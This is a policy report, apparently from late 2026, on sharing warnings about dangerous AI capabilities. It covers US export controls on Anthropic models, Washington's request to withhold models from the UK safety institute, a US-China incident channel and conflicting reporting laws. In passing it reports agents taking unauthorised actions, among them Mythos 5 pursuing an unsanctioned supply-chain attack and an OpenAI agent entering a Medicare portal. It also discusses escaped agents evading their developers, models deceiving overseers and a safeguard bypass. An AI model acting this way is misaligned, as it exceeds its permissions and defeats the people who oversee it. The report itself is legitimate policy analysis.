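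On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", more than 100 US companies and institutions including operators of critical infrastructure. Tech Policy Press reports that the permission also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. A French engineer at one of the US partners could therefore use the model, but the French government's cyber agency could not. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, did not oppose extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

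Four days later Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic began to restore access on 1 July. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that the company had agreed to steps to limit abuse of Fable 5's cyber skills. According to the letter of 26 June quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), it had also promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, but neither side explained what that meant.

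The order lasted 18 days, but ENISA waited much longer for access. AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) confirms that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, about 102 days after Anthropic's promise and 72 days after Commerce lifted the controls. The export order explains the broken promise in June, but it can't by itself explain the delay in July and August. Brussels was still negotiating during those months, and it is not public whether Anthropic, Washington or the EU's own procedures were responsible.

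### The September request

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations, so the UK's AISI did not get it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays a Financial Times report that Mythos 5.1 was the first major model a developer had kept from AISI before launch. In the same period, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

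The Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent risk assessment in August on the possible loss of access to the newest models, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the Financial Times' reporting. Some officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1, but they could not confirm it.

Politico reported on 24 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cyber policy, had made the request. The official explanation, reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), was that the United States wanted to test new models and make sure its own systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. A senior official added that this was "because they're American companies" and had been the policy for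 every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg the next day.

Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, had already told a parliamentary committee in a September letter that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. He stressed that AISI still had pre-release access to some of the most capable models, including Astra, and Mint quotes his view that its "trusted relationships" let it test models that represented jumps for the whole industry. But he could not tell the committee what Mythos 5.1 could do.

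The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its ban. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes the reversal to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, and says it covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Narayan confirmed the next day that AISI was testing new models but named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He also warned that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI has clearly worked on OpenAI's models since then, because it published its results on GPT-6.2 Astra in December. It is still unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

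### An order and a request

| | Export-control letter, June | Request, September |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent it | Commerce Department | Office of the National Cyber Director |
| What it covered | Two named models, for all foreign nationals | New models from OpenAI and Anthropic, for AISI |
| What refusal would bring | Criminal charges | No stated penalty |
| How the public learned of it | Anthropic announced it; Bloomberg published the letter four days later | Officials talked to Politico |
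| How it ended | Two further letters, on 26 and 30 June | A press report of a reversal |

An export-control letter takes effect at once, and the company has to obey it even while applying for a licence, negotiating or going to court. Because the letter is private, officials can act without first publishing a rule and hearing objections. But the letter is signed and cites a law, so lawyers can challenge it and a later letter can formally cancel it.

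A developer may lawfully refuse a request, so the force of a request comes from what else the government can do to the company. In September the government had a lot of leverage over Anthropic. The Defense Department had labelled it a supply chain risk earlier in the year, Commerce had shut down its best models in June, and the company had got them back partly by promising to work with officials on releases. Anthropic may have seen complying with the request as part of that promise. OpenAI had no such history. It shared Astra early, but the request may have come later, so the sharing proves little about whether OpenAI was willing to refuse.

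The request is in some ways harder for excluded countries to deal with than a legal restriction. In June, EU officials knew which law applied and which department to lobby, but the British government spent most of September guessing whether Anthropic or Washington had made the decision.

### Withholding a model and withholding the news

During the June order, foreign governments could still read about the models. AISI's spring results on Mythos Preview remained public. Anthropic said publicly that evening that Washington believed it had found a bypass, which was a level 1 warning of sorts, though Anthropic was sceptical. That same month, Britain and Canada publicly called on organisations to act on AI cyber risk through the Five Eyes cyber security partnership, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*.

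Glasswing partners could also pass on more specific warnings. By early June, Anthropic allowed them to share their findings with outsiders, including regulators and security teams, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*. If Cisco had used Mythos Preview to find a flaw in equipment that Dutch hospitals use, it could have told the Dutch authorities. Lutnick's letter required a licence for the models but did not mention their answers.

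US officials could try to go further in future. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that individual answers from a model might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop items the export rules already cover. Harvard Law Review points out that the June letter did not rely on this theory. If a future letter did, the four levels of detail would matter a great deal. A notice that a danger exists, or advice to disconnect a type of controller, would be hard to describe as technology for building anything. That description would fit a working attack, a detailed account of how testers drew one out of the model, or biological design data much more easily. The government can also classify its own findings.

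The September request also concerned models. Anthropic could still describe Mythos 5.1 to British officials, and it publicly presented the model as its most advanced for biology and cybersecurity. But Britain lost the chance to check those claims and to find dangers that Anthropic hadn't noticed or mentioned. With access to the model, AISI would have written its own warning and might have passed parts of it to other countries.

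Governments may also have asked companies to keep quiet without the public knowing. The June letter was confidential, and became public because Anthropic announced it. A company that agreed to keep quiet about a capability would have no reason to announce that, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

### Would reviewing models at home first make Americans safer?

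Washington's best argument for delaying a warning is that it needs time to fix vulnerabilities at home. If a new model can hack American power companies, officials want to know before more people can use it. That might justify telling allies a little later.

It is hard to say how short the delay would be, because the White House has not published a time limit or explained what a review involves. The waits in 2026 give a rough idea. The table compares them with AISI's estimate that open-weight models need four to seven months to catch up.

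| Wait | Days | Share of four months | Share of seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the June order to the first US organisations' return to Mythos 5 | 14 | 11% | 7% |
| Whole length of the June order | 18 | 15% | 8% |
| AISI's wait for Mythos 5.1, from launch to the reported reversal | 40 | 33% | 19% |
| ENISA's wait, from Anthropic's promise to testing | 102 | 84% | 48% |

The AISI figure is a minimum because nobody has confirmed that the model arrived. A two-week review would do little harm to allies, and none if the developer gave the model to AISI and the US agencies at the same time. Anthropic had done something similar with Fable 5, whose safeguards both governments helped test in the weeks before launch. Forty days is more serious because the allied institute must then run its tests and its government must reach the companies at risk.

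A two-week review can find vulnerabilities in American systems, but it can't secure them. By June the Glasswing partners had already found more serious flaws than software makers could quickly fix. If "secure US systems first" means waiting for the repairs, the review could use up the whole lead time. If it only means that US agencies finish their tests first, American systems end up no safer than if AISI had tested at the same time.

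Much of the software is also the same everywhere. On 22 October governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the web, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Nobody can repair PHP for the United States alone, because its code is public. A fix goes to everyone at once, and attackers can study it to find the flaw. A head start for Americans is more realistic where the government runs its own custom software, or where the remedy is to disconnect a machine. There, officials could use a few days' notice without telling anyone what they were doing.

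The second American argument is that powerful tools leak. Commerce wrote of "diversion risks", the danger that an export ends up with someone other than the approved buyer. Giving a foreign institute access to an unreleased model does give spies another target. But a tester who uses a model over the internet doesn't hold its weights, which stay with the company. Keeping AISI out doesn't make them harder to steal from there, and Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that the companies' own security would not stop a hostile state from stealing them.

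The June order was especially poorly suited to preventing leaks. According to a European critique published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, it sorted people by nationality rather than by threat, so it did not cover an American cybercriminal but shut out a French or British defender of critical infrastructure. Export law does focus on foreigners, and Commerce could have given licences to trusted allies, but it made its first exceptions for US organisations.

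The official's remaining reason, that these are American companies, is about who gets to decide. It has some force, since the US government answers for what American companies do and has legal power over them. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, expects Washington to keep acting this way because it increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. In that view, a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. That view helps predict what the White House will do, but it doesn't show that the delay protects anyone.

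### What a second tester adds

The British case depends partly on AISI's competence. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI had more capacity overall than CAISI. Their funding supports his comparison. CAISI gets $10 million a year, while the British government announced an extra £120 million for AISI in October. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reports that CAISI, which has since changed its name again, had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its regular assessments. Allies therefore could not count on reading CAISI's results in place of AISI's. The US review was not necessarily weak, because the National Security Agency and other bodies may do the sensitive testing in secret.

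In August, AISI's testers caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in the laboratory. In one case, Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which means breaking into a target through software that the target relies on. AISI published a study in October of why the model had done so. This came about two months after the model's launch, and after a US government test of the safeguards on its sister model, Fable 5. Without the US results on Mythos 5, outsiders cannot tell whether the US government missed the behaviour, saw it and kept quiet, or never looked for it.

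The June order recalled Fable 5 over a bypass that the US government apparently learned of after launch, even though US agencies, AISI and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. If the bypass was as serious as officials thought, testing by several groups had not been enough. But if Anthropic was right that it was trivial, a second opinion from AISI might have prevented 18 days of disruption.

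A second tester is also useful to the developers' own government, since OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to act on what Britain finds. According to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon told British MPs in October that the company could halt a model's training or release in response to evidence of danger from AISI or the intelligence agencies. Anthropic's representative said the company would withdraw a model if the evidence was convincing. They added that they can't always switch off a model that another company hosts. Evidence is therefore more useful before a release, and AISI can only provide it then if it gets the model in time.

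## Should rival states be warned?

When the White House held new models back from AISI in September 2026, Britain could complain as an ally. China could not, but that same month it agreed with the United States to open a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. China is the rival state in nearly all of this debate because its developers come closest to the American ones. It is also an affected state, since its hospitals, banks and factories use some of the same software as those in other countries.

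Any warning to China would probably have to come from the US government. An American developer that sent one on its own would run a legal risk, because the Commerce Department based its June letter to Anthropic partly on a rule about military intelligence users in China and other countries.

### The case for leaving rivals out

A warning shows the recipient what is possible. A laboratory that is unsure whether any model can find flaws in industrial control software may hesitate to spend money on the attempt. Once it hears that an American model has succeeded, it knows that the attempt can work. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists helping a rival catch up among the main risks of working with one.

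A more detailed warning also shows the recipient where to look. Suppose the United States tells China that an unreleased model has found serious flaws in a brand of industrial controller that both countries use. That evening, Chinese officials could order factories to disconnect the controllers, and China's intelligence services could start hunting for the same flaws. Knowing which product to study would save the services much of the search, and American water companies might need months to install the repair. The main danger in warning an ally is that it might leak the information, but a rival might exploit it.

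Early warnings also show how far ahead a developer is. Each one reveals that an American company had a certain capability on a certain date. After several warnings, Chinese analysts could estimate the gap by comparing those dates with their own laboratories' progress. If warnings became routine, a government that had heard nothing for six months might also conclude that American developers had found nothing new.

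Bucknall's team also describes two risks that apply mostly to joint research. Working out what a model could do to a country's infrastructure may take detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, which no government wants to give a rival. Partners could also plant backdoors (hidden access points) in tools they build together. A short written notice avoids most of the risk in both cases.

The US government leans towards keeping its advantage. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who leads on relations with China, said in November that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to stay ahead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On that view, a warning that helped Chinese laboratories catch up would weaken the defence it was meant to support. The argument is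 most persuasive for a new hacking capability in the first weeks after its discovery, when few defenders have fixed their systems and the rival doesn't yet have a comparable model.

### The case for telling them

Some dangers would spread between the United States and China. An engineered pathogen that escaped from a laboratory in one country would reach the other within weeks. Companies in both countries make DNA to order, so if an American warning about a design tool reaches only American and European suppliers, someone they turn away can place the same order in China. An AI system that had copied itself onto outside computers and was evading its developer could rent servers in either country, and shutting it down would take the help of whichever government had power over the machines.

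Chinese scholars tend to start from misuse by criminals and terrorists. Tsinghua CISS, the international security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes this as the clearest opportunity for early cooperation, with cyberattacks and biology as the logical starting points. Neither of two rival governments gains if a small group acquires a capability that only state laboratories used to have. This holds even if they distrust each other's intentions, as long as each believes the other would rather stop the group than recruit it.

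Silence is also dangerous because a rival state may mistake an AI incident for a deliberate attack. If the OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal had broken into a Chinese power company instead, engineers there would have seen an intrusion from an American company's servers, carried out with the skill they might expect of an American intelligence agency. The researcher Christopher LaRoche made this point in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 15 November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes him as writing that it was "unclear how Beijing or Washington would assure the other" that no deliberate attack was under way. A Chinese scholar quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina also fears that a malfunctioning system could be mistaken for an attack.

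If the United States had already warned China that some American models break into systems without instructions, Chinese officials would have an innocent explanation to consider when they found an intruder. A government that first offered this explanation during the crisis would sound as if it had made it up. But an intelligence agency could hide a real attack behind the same story, so the warning would have to come with some way to check the explanation, such as logs that the developer could hand over afterwards.

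The last argument is that a state that never receives a warning has little reason to send one, and the United States may need warnings from China. Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and the maker of GLM-5.2 publish their models' weights, so a dangerous capability in one of their releases would be available to any attacker on the day of publication. American defenders could prepare only if they heard about it beforehand. The idea that a few American notices would prompt Chinese ones is speculative, since Beijing could read them and send nothing. But Washington could test it with a vague notice that reveals little, and stop if nothing came back.

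### What rivals have shared before

The best-known precedent is the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without a code. In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic designs with the Soviet Union. Both sides benefited, because an accidental or unauthorised explosion in either country could have started a war. Bucknall and colleagues add that the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapon secrets.

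In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied when states help rivals keep their nuclear weapons safe and secure. He compared American dealings with the Soviet Union, and later with Russia, China and Pakistan, and found that cooperation depended on the technology as well as on relations between the countries. The leading state can describe the idea behind a simple device and leave the other side to build its own. With a complex device, its experts have to work with the other side's and pass on practical know-how, which could reveal how the weapons work. They will do that only if they have built up trust over years, as American and Russian weapons scientists did around the end of the Cold War.

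Ding's result suggests that rivals that barely trust each other can exchange short notices, but that anything requiring experts to explain their methods has to wait for better relations. The result applies imperfectly to AI, because a lock only makes a nuclear weapon safer, while a warning about a hacking model describes something like the weapon. The nuclear precedent therefore supports sharing remedies much more than findings, since methods for containing an AI agent or screening DNA orders are closer to the lock.

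RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a similar lesson from the nuclear case. The United States may want to make its competitors safer for its own safety, but it should avoid helping China build more capable AI. RAND suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation and focus on subjects such as risk management and incident reporting. It also argues that later cooperation might depend on contact between experts now.

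Brookings, another American think tank, is more open than RAND to technical discussion between the two countries. It recommends that each side share the tools and approaches it has developed for a short list of narrowly defined model risks. Once both sides had regained a minimum of trust, they could agree on limits to what models may do or to their release. Both think tanks would begin with something narrow, but they differ on how much the two countries can safely share about their methods.

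Bucknall and colleagues sort four areas of safety research by how risky they are to share with a rival.

| Area | What it involves | Their judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to check a claim about a model or data centre, such as how much computing power a training run used | Easier |
| Protocols | Written procedures and good practice, including what counts as an incident and who should hear of it | Easier |
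| Infrastructure | Shared computing power and research software | Harder |
| Evaluations | Tests of what models can do | Harder |

Protocols carry little risk because they mostly record what both sides already know. Evaluations can touch on national security, especially tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear skills, which may reveal the knowledge used to create them. An early warning involves both. Its format, recipients and triggers are matters of protocol, but its contents usually come from an evaluation. So two rivals could design a warning system quite safely and still disagree about what to put in it.

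The paper's judgments rest on reasoning about risks. It did not measure what happened when rivals shared such research or try to estimate the benefits of cooperation in each area. One of its examples, the Open Skies Treaty, may help governments decide what a warning should contain. The treaty let countries fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to take pictures, using certified sensors with a resolution agreed beforehand, so each country knew roughly how much the others would see. Governments could likewise agree in advance which facts a warning would include and which it would always leave out.

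### Two warnings that reached China

Software companies have been telling Chinese firms about unpatched flaws for years, which gives some evidence about what happens when a rival is warned. In June 2017, researchers at Google told the chipmaker Intel about the flaws later known as Meltdown and Spectre, which affected most modern chips and let one program read another's data. Intel and its partners worked on repairs in secret and planned to announce the flaws on 9 January 2018, but the news got out about a week early.

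The Wall Street Journal reported that month, in *Intel Warned Chinese Companies of Chip Flaws Before U.S. Government* (2018), that Intel had told a small group of customers about the flaws, including the computer maker Lenovo and the cloud provider Alibaba. An official at the Department of Homeland Security said its staff had learned of the flaws from the news. Intel said it had meant to brief others, including the US government, before the planned disclosure date. A former National Security Agency employee thought Beijing had almost certainly learned of the flaws through the companies, but Alibaba called this baseless speculation. There is no public evidence that China used the flaws.

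Intel warned Alibaba early because a cloud provider keeps many customers' data on the same chips, so Alibaba, like Amazon and Google, had to install repairs before the announcement. Anthropic used much the same reasoning when it chose its first Glasswing partners. But Intel left its customers' governments until later, so the country with the most to protect may have learned of the flaw after its main rival did. A developer that warns a company in a rival state should assume that the rival's government will find out.

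Microsoft's experience in 2025 is more worrying. Its Active Protections Program gives security companies details of flaws shortly before it releases patches, so their products can block attacks from the first day. In July 2025 attackers used flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into hundreds of organisations. Microsoft blamed hackers linked to the Chinese state for some of the attacks. The first attempts came around 7 July, the day before Microsoft released its patches and some days after it had notified programme members. Microsoft looked into a possible leak but has not published proof of one. The attackers may have found the flaws another way, since a researcher had demonstrated a SharePoint attack at a hacking contest in May.

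Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that Microsoft would stop giving "proof of concept" code, a working demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, to firms in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, including China. These firms would instead get a written description at the same time as the patch. Microsoft still tells Chinese firms about its flaws because their customers also use Windows, but it withholds the part most useful to an attacker and delays the rest until defenders can act on it.

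### What each level of detail gives away

Both arguments change as a warning becomes more detailed. The table uses the same four levels as before, from telling a state that a danger exists to letting it use the model itself.

| Level | What a rival gains | What everyone gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. That a danger exists | Proof that the capability is possible; a hint about the developer's lead | Defenders on alert; less risk that officials take an accident for an attack |
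| 2. What is exposed and how to protect it | The names of products or checks to attack | Repairs in places from which harm could spread |
| 3. Test results and methods | A yardstick for its own models; ideas about how to improve them | A second opinion; tests that both sides understand |
| 4. The model, or the techniques that draw the capability out | The capability | Very little beyond what a patch or an instruction would provide |

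At level 1, how much a rival gains from a warning depends on how long the developer plans to keep the model private. Chinese officials could read Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and AISI's December results on the Astra models, so a private notice two or three weeks earlier would have told them little they weren't about to learn anyway. A notice would reveal much more if a company had a far more capable model that it planned to use internally for a year. The argument for excluding rivals supports telling them nothing only in that situation.

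The two arguments conflict most often at Level 2, and the answer there depends on the danger. A notice about an AI agent that has escaped its developer's control would describe how to recognise the agent and list which connections to block. A rival could hardly use that information to attack anyone, and the rival's help might be essential. In biology, the US government could advise Chinese DNA suppliers to check their customers more carefully without revealing which kinds of design evade existing screening. A cyber notice that names an unpatched product would be far more dangerous to share.

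Delaying the notice can solve part of the cyber problem. In the industrial controller example, suppose there is a 50% chance that China would use the notice to mount an attack, which would cost the United States $500 million if nobody had made repairs. Suppose also that the United States would gain $25 million if Chinese factories were safe, because American companies buy from them. On the first day, the expected harm is $250 million, ten times the gain. The expected harm falls as Americans install the repair, and it reaches $25 million once they have fixed 90% of the controllers. After that, sending the notice is worthwhile.

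The numbers are invented, but they show how the same notice can go to different countries on different dates. By the same test, an ally with a 2% chance of leaking should get the notice on the first day. People who disagree about China's intentions will also disagree about the date. Someone who puts the chance of an attack at 10%, for example, would send China the notice once Americans had repaired half of the controllers.

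The repairs may stall well short of 90%, but secrecy also loses its value once an open-weight model can find the same flaws, which may take only a few months. China can then find them without American help. The calculation also leaves out the benefits of avoiding a misreading and receiving warnings in return, which both favour an earlier date. If officials fear that the notice would reveal the size of America's lead, that favours a later one.

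At level 3 the exclusion argument is usually stronger. China can disconnect a machine without knowing how testers got a model to complete an attack, and the methods could improve its own attacks. Summary scores are less sensitive. The hardest case is a model that deceives its overseers. Detailed results would help Chinese developers recognise the same behaviour in their own systems, which is good for everyone, but research on controlling models can also make them more useful. For example, training models on human feedback made them better behaved and more capable.

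Nobody in this debate proposes giving a rival the model itself, so both sides agree about most of the table. Those who want to exclude China can accept sending it a level 1 notice about a model that will soon be public and instructions for containing an escaped agent, and those who want to include it can accept withholding a list of unpatched flaws. The two sides disagree about how long to delay level 2 cyber notices and whether to mention models that will stay secret.

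### The US-China channel

The two governments had talked about AI before 2026. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping first discussed it at a summit in 2023, officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two leaders agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. China saw the Geneva talks mainly as a way to steady the relationship, according to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, an article in Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. The American side, led by the White House National Security Council and the State Department, cared more about security and managing risk.

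Donald Trump and Xi Jinping revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry said they had agreed to hold talks on AI between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations in September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called these discussions candid, in-depth and constructive. The presidents then met in Washington. The White House announced the results on 25 September, and the Chinese government did so the next day.

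The American and Chinese announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical. Both include a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, while the Chinese text calls it AI. The next exchange was due "by November" in the American version and "in November" in the Chinese one. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

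Neither announcement defines an incident. Stephen Wu, who founded an investment fund called Carthage Capital, asked whether the word covered a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. The definition determines whether the channel could carry early warnings, because a dangerous capability that has harmed nobody is not an incident in the ordinary sense.

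Bessent has said the most about what the channel is for. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on 11 November that, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, he described a direct line on which either side could promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving AI. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but its wording of another part of the speech matches a quotation in The Straits Times. In that part, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He did not say that either side would report its test results.

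*Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report in Mint, describes the arrangement more loosely. It reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng had created a dialogue in which the countries could notify each other of threats related to AI. A newly discovered capability could count as a threat. But "threat" comes from a journalist's summary, and the official texts use the narrower word.

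Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. In the Chinese account, carried by Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control.

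It is unclear whether this was the exchange due by November. The leaders discussed AI that month, so both governments could say they had kept their promise. But reports from the following days do not describe a separate meeting of officials under the dialogue's name, a definition of an incident or a list of contacts. The next opportunity was a fourth Trump-Xi meeting, planned for the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

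Other disputes were making cooperation harder. On 16 November the Commerce Department had restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, a move Beijing opposed. Jensen Huang had resigned as head of the chipmaker Nvidia after his relationship with a suspected Chinese agent was disclosed. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the chip curbs as one of several tests of the improvement in relations. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Trump's confidence in America's lead gave him more room to approve talks on AI, but Chan thought an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

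### From a phone line to a warning

A channel works only if someone answers and knows what to do. After the US military shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. In a crisis over an AI intrusion, Chinese officials might likewise refuse to talk until they had decided what had happened, even though a call would help most before then.

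Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body to avoid this problem. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers meet regularly to discuss encounters at sea and in the air. They conclude from such precedents that talks survive when meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both sides see some value in attending. The new body would agree on definitions, share routine information about risks and incidents, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Its working groups would include technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists.

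Routine information sharing is the part of the plan closest to early warning. Officials who had exchanged ordinary notices every month would already know each other's names and formats when a serious one arrived. But the plan still centres on incidents, and a rule for capabilities would have to specify which findings trigger a notice, such as a model completing a whole attack on a test network without help.

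Each government must also be able to judge the technical warnings it receives. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that agreement between leaders produces only "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and approve follow-up. The US Treasury leads on China, but CAISI and the intelligence agencies understand the models, so the Treasury would have to pass them a Chinese warning about a new hacking model before anyone could tell whether it was serious. Several Chinese ministries took part in the Geneva dialogue, so an American warning could get lost on that side too.

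Warnings would also be hard to verify. Washington would have to decide whether a Chinese warning was honest, exaggerated to make American companies pause, or a trick to find out what the US already knew. Beijing would have the same doubts about American warnings. Repeated small, accurate notices would help. The verification research that Bucknall and colleagues consider relatively safe to share might also help, although most of the methods they describe for checking claims about AI are at an early stage.

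### What Chinese developers and institutes disclose

China is outside the network of AI safety institutes, and in 2024 it had no official national institute to represent it. Adan and colleagues suggested that members who did not want to admit the Chinese government as a whole could admit particular researchers or organisations as observers. They named the Shanghai AI Lab, which has published tests of whether models help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and an institute at Tsinghua that studies international AI governance. They also named the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which tests models but belongs to a government ministry. They thought short projects were the safest way to start, because a failed collaboration would end with the project.

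Observers would learn about testing methods and contribute their own. They would be poorly suited to passing on warnings, because a university researcher has no authority to speak for Beijing and may have to report what they hear. But American and Chinese scientists already write more papers together than scientists from any other two countries, and since 2017 China has been the most common foreign partner for American researchers on AI safety. Ding found that sharing anything complicated requires ties like these.

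Some Chinese companies have made promises similar to those of Western companies. Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, was among the first to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and several leading Chinese developers have signed a set of safety commitments drawn up by CAICT. Under the Seoul text, a Zhipu finding that was too sensitive to publish would go to its home government in Beijing. The United States and other countries would then depend on Beijing to pass it on, just as China would depend on Washington to pass on such a finding from OpenAI.

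Some test results are also public. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Lab published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which assessed Chinese and foreign models for dangers including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. The lab concluded that none had crossed its "red lines", though several were in the zone that calls for extra precautions. DeepSeek included safety tests with its paper on R1, which *Nature* published in September 2025, about eight months after DeepSeek released the model's weights.

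These documents help other countries understand Chinese models, but they came out when anyone could already use those models. Publishing the weights is itself disclosure at level 4, to everyone at once and with no lead time. A useful warning about an open-weight model has to come before publication, while the developer can still delay the release or tell software makers what to repair. No Chinese developer has publicly reported giving a foreign government such a warning.

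## What happens when countries' reporting duties conflict?

Developers have mostly decided for themselves whether to warn a foreign government, but a growing number of laws now require them to report certain dangers and incidents. One company can owe reports on the same event to the EU, California, New York and Illinois, each with its own deadline and definition of a reportable event. A developer with enough lawyers can usually obey all of these laws, but not when one government forbids a report that another requires.

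### The laws side by side

In the table, "capability" marks a duty that begins when a model becomes able to do something, and "harm" marks one that begins only after something has gone wrong. The three American states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The EU presumes a model has "high impact capabilities" at a tenth of that, 10^25.

| Law | What sets off a report | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Secrecy | May the authority pass it abroad? |
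|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Capability: the model has, or will have, "high impact capabilities" | The model's developer | European Commission | Two weeks | Officials must protect trade secrets; the Commission publishes a list of these models | Yes, to regulators that have a confidentiality agreement with the EU |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Harm: a serious incident | Developers of the models covered by Article 52 | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Officials must protect trade secrets | Yes, on the same terms |
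| California, SB 53 | Harm, or a model that deceives its developer | Developers of frontier models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Exempt from public-records requests | The law names only state bodies and the US federal government |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | As in California | Developers of frontier models with a link to New York | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Exempt from public-records requests | To "other governmental entities", which the law does not define |
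| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | Developers of frontier models | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | 72 hours | Exempt from public-records requests | The law names only state bodies and the US federal government |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Neither: the amount of computing power triggers a duty to manage risks and file the results | Developers above a computing threshold | Ministry of Science and ICT | None for a single incident | No special rule in the safety article | No rule in the safety article |
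| China, 2021 rules on software flaws | A flaw in a product, before any harm | The product's maker | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | 48 hours | Strict limits on publishing a flaw before the repair | No rule for the ministry; companies and researchers may not tell most foreigners about an unpublished flaw |

The EU AI Act only requires serious incident reports "without undue delay", but the Code of Practice, which developers can choose to sign, sets deadlines in days. *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a guide by the law firm BCLP, lists a deadline of two days if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The longest deadline is 15 days. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the developer must then send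 an update every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

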